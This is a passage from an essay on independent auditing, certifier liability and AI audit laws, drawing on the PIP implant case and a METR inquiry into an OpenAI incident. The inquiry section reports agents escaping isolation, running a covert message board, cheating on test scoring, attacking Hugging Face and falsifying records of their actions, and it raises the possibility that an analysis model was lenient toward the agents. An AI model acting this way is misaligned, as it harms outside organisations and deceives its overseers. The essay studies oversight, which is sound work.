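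French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision after the company had paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation (Le Quotidien du Médecin). The Cour de cassation annulled the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which held the company liable only for the period from September 2006 (Le Quotidien du Médecin).

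In a second, larger case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence also found TÜV Rheinland liable. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, whose documents did not show that they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

TÜV Rheinland appealed again. It argued that an auditor could not have spotted the missing gel without sorting through orders for all of PIP's raw materials and allowing for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland was at fault. Its auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit, and they had audited PIP's purchasing department.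 One question to Nusil would have exposed the deception. A surprise visit would have too, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they expected auditors.

The German and French courts therefore differed on the facts as well as the law. The German courts assumed that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, but the French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department and overlooked an obvious discrepancy, which is harder to excuse.

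The 2023 ruling made the finding of fault against TÜV Rheinland final, thirteen years after the inspectors' visit, but left open which women it owed compensation and how much. The appeal court had held the certifier responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation annulled that part of the judgment as contradictory and sent the claims to the appeal court in Lyon.

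EU rules changed much sooner. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, saying there was no established practice for them, and the EU later made them compulsory. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies, so the EU adopted something like Gujarat's surprise visits without its random assignment or payment from a common pool. The surprise visitors in Gujarat also checked the auditors by repeating a sample of their tests, whereas the unannounced visits to implant factories are made by the manufacturer's own notified body. National authorities supervise the notified bodies, but that is not the same as repeating a sample of their tests.

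### What liability adds, and when it is too much

Liability can make up for some of a certifier's lack of independence. Suppose a certifier expects to earn g from keeping a client happy, and a careless certificate has a probability q of leading to a successful claim of size L. Ignoring the cost of the checks themselves, carelessness stops paying when

q × L > g

In 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. For 13,456 women, that would be about €40 million. If a client is worth €50,000 a year for ten years, g is €500,000. Even a 2% chance of a €40 million claim has an expected cost of €800,000, which is more than g. The client cannot easily protect the certifier from such claims because, as Langenbucher points out, a contract between the two cannot waive the rights of people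 outside it.

Liability is also useful when auditors are already independent. A randomly assigned auditor on a flat fee has no reason to lie for the plant, but also no financial reason to work hard. The rechecks in Gujarat gave auditors that reason, and the threat of a lawsuit could do the same where rechecking is difficult. But the threat is weak if victims must spend a decade in court, or if even a smaller disaster would bankrupt the certifier, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the AI developer.

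Too much liability, on the other hand, can drive away honest clients. Suppose a strictly liable certifier has 100 clients, one of which is committing a fraud that will lead to €40 million in claims. If the certifier can't tell which one, it has to add €400,000 to every client's fee. If 50 honest clients then decide the certificate is no longer worth the price, the extra charge for the remaining 50 rises to €800,000, and more honest clients leave. The fraudulent client is likely to stay because it has the most to gain from a certificate.

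Langenbucher lists this problem, known as adverse selection, among several standard objections to strict liability for auditors. Insurers may refuse to cover claims from an unknown number of strangers over an unknown number of years. Certifiers may also demand excessive precautions from their clients, or leave the business. If the law requires a certificate and too few certifiers remain, even a safe product can't be sold.

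The French courts were more moderate, holding TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence rather than for every harmful implant. Legislators could also cap the damages, as long as the expected cost of carelessness stayed higher than the client's value to the auditor.

Compulsory insurance does not guarantee that victims can claim. The EU's old rules on medical devices required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this requirement did not in itself entitle patients to compensation. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement, and Langenbucher thinks the insurance is more likely to cover claims by the AI developer than claims by injured outsiders.

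### From implants to AI agents

Langenbucher divides AI assessors into established audit and law firms, specialist start-ups, and publicly accredited bodies such as the notified bodies under the AI Act. Start-ups have little reputation to lose and may win clients most quickly by issuing generous certificates. Established firms have more reputation to protect, but may also want to sell consulting to the companies they assess. The AI Act forbids notified bodies from doing consulting that could compromise their judgement. But developers of most high-risk systems can assess themselves, and those who use a notified body can usually choose which one.

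Langenbucher argues against strict liability for AI assessors because they may not be best placed to prevent the harm. Words such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning, and assessors often see only part of a system. Vague standards also make negligence claims difficult. The French judges could say that TÜV Rheinland should have compared the gel PIP had bought with the implants it had made. A judge would find it much harder to say which of many possible tests a careful assessor would have run on a payment agent.

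Langenbucher therefore relies mainly on transparency and governance. Assessors would publish their methods, and each client would receive a short certificate or score that did not reveal its trade secrets. Assessors would have to be accredited and independent of their clients, under rules modelled on those for notified bodies. At each client, a board committee or similar group with enough technical knowledge would deal with the assessor and make sure managers understood the findings.

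If TÜV Rheinland had published its methods, surgeons might have learned that it always announced its visits to PIP and did not test the implants, and they might have trusted its certificate less. Accreditation and formal independence are less reassuring, because TÜV Rheinland was subject to rules on both, and Gujarat's auditors had to be certified and to rotate between clients. Langenbucher's proposals also let the assessed company choose and pay its assessor in most cases, the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat.

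A regulator could go further with the payment agents by having the forty banks pay into a common fund and using it to hire a randomly assigned assessor for the model they share. A second assessor would repeat a fifth of the tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year for complicated companies, because it takes time to learn how they work. Random assignment also requires enough competent assessors. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat study, but far fewer may be able to examine an advanced AI model.

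The comparison with pollution is weakest on measurement. A factory's waste water has a legal limit in milligrams per litre, and two competent laboratories should get similar results. Some questions about an agent are almost as simple, such as how many of 10,000 old invoices it pays into the right account. Rare failures are harder to recheck. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, an assessor who tries it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. A second assessor who does see one has no evidence that the first was dishonest. In Gujarat, 44% of the rechecked readings in the ordinary system were over the limit, so chance can hardly explain why auditors reported only 16% over it.

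Other questions have no fixed limit. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether an agent's safeguards are adequate, or whether it should have phoned a supplier before paying. A bonus like Gujarat's for agreeing with the rechecks could then do harm, because assessors would try to guess the second assessor's answer and would all start using the same tests. No assessor would then find a danger that those tests don't detect.

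On such questions, a regulator could still check whether the assessor had done the work by asking for the test logs, rerunning a few tests and calling some of the employees the assessor claimed to have interviewed. These checks would expose invented results like those in Gujarat, but not poor judgement by an honest assessor.

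## An AI company invites outside investigators: OpenAI, METR and the Hugging Face incident

The non-profit evaluator METR took no fee from OpenAI for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it didn't depend on the company for income the way Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories. But METR had no legal right to see anything. OpenAI invited it in, agreed which questions it could ask, and could remove confidential material from its report.

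METR published its findings and OpenAI published its own report on 26 August 2026. The two overlap less than one might expect, and OpenAI's report contains the most embarrassing facts about the company.

### From a note in May to an alarm in July

OpenAI runs many of its agents on computers that are supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the isolation began to fail in the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Others found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. In late May an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was using the board and that agents were getting onto the internet without permission.

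On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a test of the agents' hacking skills and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared software service that hosted the board. Security staff found that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline and repaired it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of the response still did not know that the message board existed.

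The agents set up a new board on 8 July. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had used it and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were mostly trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents left their test environment to look for clues about the scoring, and some falsified records of their own actions to practise making a cheat look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the agents gained nothing from this.

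Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Two reports on the same day

Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI's staff validate their account of what the agents had done on the two companies' networks. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The review's report covers events from May onwards and gives OpenAI's explanation of the causes and its plans to prevent a repeat.

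METR sent two investigators, and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, supplied a third. They studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, mostly in the week from 7 July.

The missed warnings are known from OpenAI's own report, which disclosed what its team had seen in late May and the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. Axios drew on that report for *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a story it could not have written from METR's report. METR could examine the period that included the 27 June alarm, but its questions did not cover how OpenAI's staff had responded. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess whether its claims were correct.

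An internal inquiry can evidently be quite candid, but outsiders still don't know who advised against stopping the test, what that person had been told about the sighting in May, or whether anyone senior heard about either. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" instead of "could" in its blog post of the same day. An outside investigator with the right documents might have been able to determine which word was correct.

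OpenAI's account of the causes also lacks an outside check, because only OpenAI has examined the training data. The company found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. It also found that attempts to probe its systems increased and that the training then reinforced those attempts. If this is right, the agents had partly learned this behaviour in training, and fixing the test alone would not be enough.

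### The six questions, put to METR's inquiry

OpenAI chose its investigators, but they had publicly asked for more access than it then gave them. It also gave them free use of its AI models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. This was a large sum for six days' work, but METR used it for the inquiry and could not keep it. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it had little need for OpenAI's money.

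Control over the scope mattered much more. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions had they received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It is a fair question, since the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. It is also comfortable for OpenAI, because it directs attention to the test.

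The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated, whether OpenAI had investigated properly and whether its remedies would help. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' deeper intrusion into OpenAI's own network between 13 and 19 July.

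Some limits were reasonable for a short inquiry, and METR disclosed all of them. But a court or regulator would probably start with the questions that were excluded. In the case of the forty banks, the equivalent would be letting investigators study how the agents misread the notices but not ask who approved the overnight update.

METR's access improved a good deal during the inquiry. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July, and supplied about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. It added about 200 more during the visit. But OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR could not tell how much the search had missed.

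On a second visit in August, METR used the message board to check how complete its transcripts were. It drew a random sample of messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it could initially trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that METR had transcripts of roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

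OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR sampled 100 messages of all kinds. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent in the set, leaving one untraced. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would include at most one such message only about 4% of the time. So METR could be fairly confident that it had transcripts from nearly all the agents that wrote on the board.

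The extra records changed the findings. METR learned only on its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records, which they did in at least 96 transcripts. METR had told OpenAI that it was willing to publish on incomplete data as long as it could describe the gaps. That right probably gave METR some leverage, since OpenAI would have disliked publishing its own report next to one in which METR said most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

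METR still had to take some things on trust. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system that stored it to alter messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did but can't rule it out.

METR was guaranteed the right to publish a general description of the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but they have to rely on METR's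 judgement of what was important.

No one was required to act on a bad finding, though OpenAI did announce changes of its own. It now requires automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alarm had also gone off on 27 June.

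METR could not assess these remedies in August, but in October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Invited reviewers can therefore return to a subject they had to leave out, but only if the company invites them again. The August inquiry met none of the three conditions for regulator-grade review.

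### Reading the records with a model that took part

METR had three people and a few weeks to review the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, or more than thirty years of full-time work.

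It therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release had powered nearly all the others. The investigators read selected passages themselves and tried to check the AI-written analysis, but it ran to well over a thousand pages and much of it was hard to follow.

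Some of the errors were careless. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since other agents on the message board had approved the action.

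A second reader adds very little if it is as lenient as the first. METR also considered the worse possibility that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it to protect other agents. METR found no specific evidence of this but was not confident it would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. METR counted the messages largely with text searches, so the total hardly depends on the model's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers does depend on it, but breaking into another company's servers is fairly conspicuous. The weaknesses most affect the finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because a lenient reader would tend to miss evidence against it. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they also relied partly on automated monitoring, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of someone who had read the transcripts independently.

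Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the incident tested in the real world whether people can use AI to counter dangerous AI, and that the idea fell short. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The model used in the inquiry was unreliable and too charitable, but it was fast, and METR says the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it.

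METR could have measured the problem by planting deceptive acts in copies of the transcripts and counting how many the model flagged. If it flagged 40% of the planted acts and also found 20 real ones, the true number would be about 50 (20 divided by 0.4), assuming the real ones were equally hard to spot. Using another developer's model might also help, but OpenAI would have to agree to show a competitor's model its agents' private reasoning, and the trading tests described earlier suggest that models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

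### What METR had to lose

METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that it worried its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in the future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

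Investigators rarely disclose this, and the disclosure makes METR easier to trust. It also confirms the main objection to the arrangement, which is that OpenAI could tell the public that independent researchers had investigated, even though they could not examine its own decisions and needed its goodwill to be invited back. OpenAI accurately described the inquiry as one into "model alignment issues", but many people will remember only the word "independent". Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal investigator partly because investigations like this one depend on the company's consent.

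METR responds that OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, and that its openness sets an excellent precedent. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, repeats the point for Redwood's side of the team. OpenAI did cooperate by extending the visit twice, making researchers available in a busy period and supplying data that made its own agents look worse.

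The investigation was also much quicker than the SEC's inquiry into Knight. The investigators arrived eight days after OpenAI's public disclosure and published four weeks later. Because METR has good relations with several developers, it has also obtained other results that no company's own staff could have. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and it documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions.

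The investigation sets a precedent for the terms of outside review as well as for inviting it. The next company with an embarrassing incident can let outsiders investigate seven questions about its agents and none about its managers, and point out that METR accepted those terms before. METR could reasonably have decided that a limited inquiry was better than none. But a developer that wants credit for outside scrutiny has little reason to offer more than the last one did.

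More funding would not remove the pressure that METR describes. Even an investigator with a guaranteed income and no need to work with OpenAI again might soften the wording of a report to avoid scaring off other companies. A legal right to investigate would remove most of that worry, because investigators could not lose access to the next incident by publishing a harsh report.

### What a full inquiry would need

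Just before it began work at OpenAI, METR had set out what a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, and the August inquiry fell well short of it:

| What METR says a thorough inquiry needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind most of the attack |
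| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, for the agreed dates |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| For still deeper inquiries, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the scope |
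| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI's offices, with drafting in between |

Running the internal model would have been especially useful. METR could have given it the same impossible tasks with and without a message board, to find out whether the agents needed encouragement from others before they attacked an outside company. OpenAI had taken the sensible precaution of deactivating the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI says it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so a later investigator might still be able to run the experiment.

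Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access. An investigator's copy of the training data would be valuable to competitors and attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the company's premises, as METR did, reduces this risk without limiting what the investigator can learn.

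On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face incident, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. Painter said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" from AI systems.

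The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports both Hawley's statement and a lawsuit that an advocacy group had filed against OpenAI the day before the hearing. With Altman absent, the senators could question someone who had studied the agents closely, but not the head of the company that had let the test continue. METR could not make up for his absence, because it had agreed not to investigate the decision to let the test continue.

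### METR's work at Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it was in fact online, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had not broken out of a test environment, though that difference may not have mattered much to the affected organisations.

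Anthropic had found the three cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Preparing for an outside review had thus helped to uncover an incident before METR examined anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search, because a method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude was also judging transcripts of Claude, which raises the same doubts as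 METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR. As of late November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. The list is not conclusive, because it omits METR's August report on OpenAI.

METR has meanwhile published reviews of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought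 its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this critical review but allowed its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can distort what the public learns even if the published reviews are unaltered. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and vetoes two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, only two of them critical, and the reviewers for all eight can truthfully state that the company removed nothing from their reports.

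Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new policy on independent evaluators, and they expected later work to have different terms. Two METR reports in November did have different terms. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, considered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

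| | OpenAI incident, August | Anthropic risk report, October | Anthropic research, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Private risk report and extensive internal data |
| Company's power over publication | Could redact non-public information | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information |
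| What METR could disclose | Scope and terms, and whether important information was missing | That Anthropic had redacted nothing | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| What the company removed | Some technical details, and all but thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning | Nothing | In the research assessment, most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

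The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a company has been, because a reviewer who sees only what the company has already written up will have little confidential information to reveal. Anthropic redacted nothing when METR had seen one document, but a great deal when METR had seen much more.

Anthropic said it made the November redactions to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and a government might share it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Other experts might interpret it differently, but these terms don't let them see it. A public body with a right to the full text could show it to a second group of reviewers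 in confidence.

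## Auditors required by law: Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has decided to approve auditors but not to require anyone to hire them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and deeper assessments, and would let the federal government suspend a dangerous model.

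Nobody has yet carried out an audit under any of these measures, so their wording is all there is to judge. Under both state laws and the federal bill as introduced in July 2026, the company picks its own auditor. Factories in Gujarat also picked their own auditors when those auditors filed false pollution readings.

### What an Illinois auditor certifies

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information, but Illinois was the first state to also require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law covers developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency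 and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

Each of these developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models that only its own staff use. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's whistleblower provisions start a year earlier.

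The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators considering their own bill, lists what the Illinois audit involves. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and evidence, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

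The developer has to publish a high-level summary. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency, which enforce the law, can read the audit reports. These terms are better than those of METR's October review at Anthropic, which let the company veto the whole review. But the law gives private individuals no right to sue over breaches, so a damning report would do little by itself to help the unpaid subcontractor in the forty-bank example.

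Compliance is also narrower than safety. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new version of its payment model on 10,000 old invoices. The auditor can check that the developer ran the tests. But if the framework doesn't cover what happens when forty banks switch to the new version on the same night, the auditor may still be able to certify that the developer followed it. Knight Capital's reviewers made a similar mistake when they confirmed that the existing controls worked without asking which were missing. The law reduces this danger by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but the company decides how thoroughly to cover them.

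Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist for AI. The California committee quotes a letter from four business groups that called today's AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled procedures and enough resources for complex audits. The groups were opposing another audit bill at the time, so they had a reason to overstate the problem. Still, until the profession agrees on standards, an auditor who spends a week at a company could sign the same certificate as one who spends three months.

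### California approves auditors that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The first IVOs may be designated after that date, because the deadline applies only to the rules.

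The agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical experts and whether it is free of the client's control. An IVO may charge its clients a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO must report changes in its methods, governance and funding to the agency and the legislature every year. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies when it drafts the rules. A companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

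SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or anyone to publish an IVO's findings, and it gives IVOs no legal right of access. On its own, it adds little review. It may matter more in combination with Illinois's law, because a developer that must hire an auditor there could choose one that California has vetted. Few auditors are available yet to meet the demand Illinois has created, and California is trying to increase the supply.

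California had also tried to create demand for independent AI audits. The Assembly committee lists five earlier bills that would have required them in at least one version. Legislators removed the requirement from several of these bills before passing them, including SB 53, the state's main law on advanced AI. As of July 2026, no AI audit requirement had become law in California.

### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

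The first version of SB 813, in March 2025, gave companies a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The defence also covered companies that only used the system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued either the company or the developer.

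Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care until the claimant produced evidence to the contrary. The bill stalled in committee in May, according to the bill tracker Plural (2025). By January 2026, the presumption had disappeared from the main list of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Under a much weaker clause in the final law, the fact that an AI system underwent an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from that system.

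The argument for legal protection is that a voluntary audit is expensive and shows outsiders a company's weaknesses, so few companies will volunteer without a reward. Senator McNerney's office presented the protection in 2025 as something developers would receive in return for meeting voluntary standards. It would also have given developers more certainty. A developer can't easily predict which tests a jury will think it should have run on a payment agent, whereas a certifier could provide a list beforehand. After the presumption had gone, the trade association TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". (TechNet had opposed the version with incentives as well.)

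The Senate committee mainly objected that a company with a certificate would have little reason to keep looking for dangers. A company using a certified system might avoid investigating it, because evidence that it knew of a danger could turn carelessness into intentional misconduct and remove the defence. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the only penalty would be losing their designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent claimants, added that the reward for certification was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it met a good standard, and that a court should be free to find the standard poor.

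A small calculation shows how the reward and the incentive pull against each other. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 million a year in injury claims, and a further safety check would halve the risk for $600,000 a year. Without legal protection, the check saves $1 million, so the developer buys it. If a certificate defeats a share s of the claims, the check saves only (1 − s) × $1 million, and is worth buying only if

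(1 − s) × 1,000,000 > 600,000

which means that s must be below 40%. A complete defence removes the financial reason for the check, and so does a presumption that defeats half the claims. A presumption that defeats a quarter of them preserves it, but then the certificate is worth less and fewer developers will apply for one.

Supporters could reply that the certifier can require the check as a condition of the certificate, but that works only for checks the certifier has thought of. Liability also covers dangers that nobody has listed, and those are where a new technology is most likely to cause trouble.

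The defence would also have been a poor trade-off because it applied to personal injury and property damage, the claims for which negligence law works best. It would probably have made no difference to a subcontractor who had lost only money. California's final wording seems better to me than either earlier version, since a thorough audit can still help an honest company, but a superficial audit can't block a claim. Companies have only a weak incentive to join a voluntary scheme under this wording, but a state can solve that by making audits compulsory, as Illinois did.

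### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its number is H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from July, sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it:

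| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a framework, hire an auditor every year, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
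| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted material, though the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises.

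The IVO has a harder job, because it must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license IVOs after finding that they were independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. An IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for it to be softened first. Officials could demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, order another assessment to check the findings, and review the developer's redactions to the public version. METR had none of this support when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

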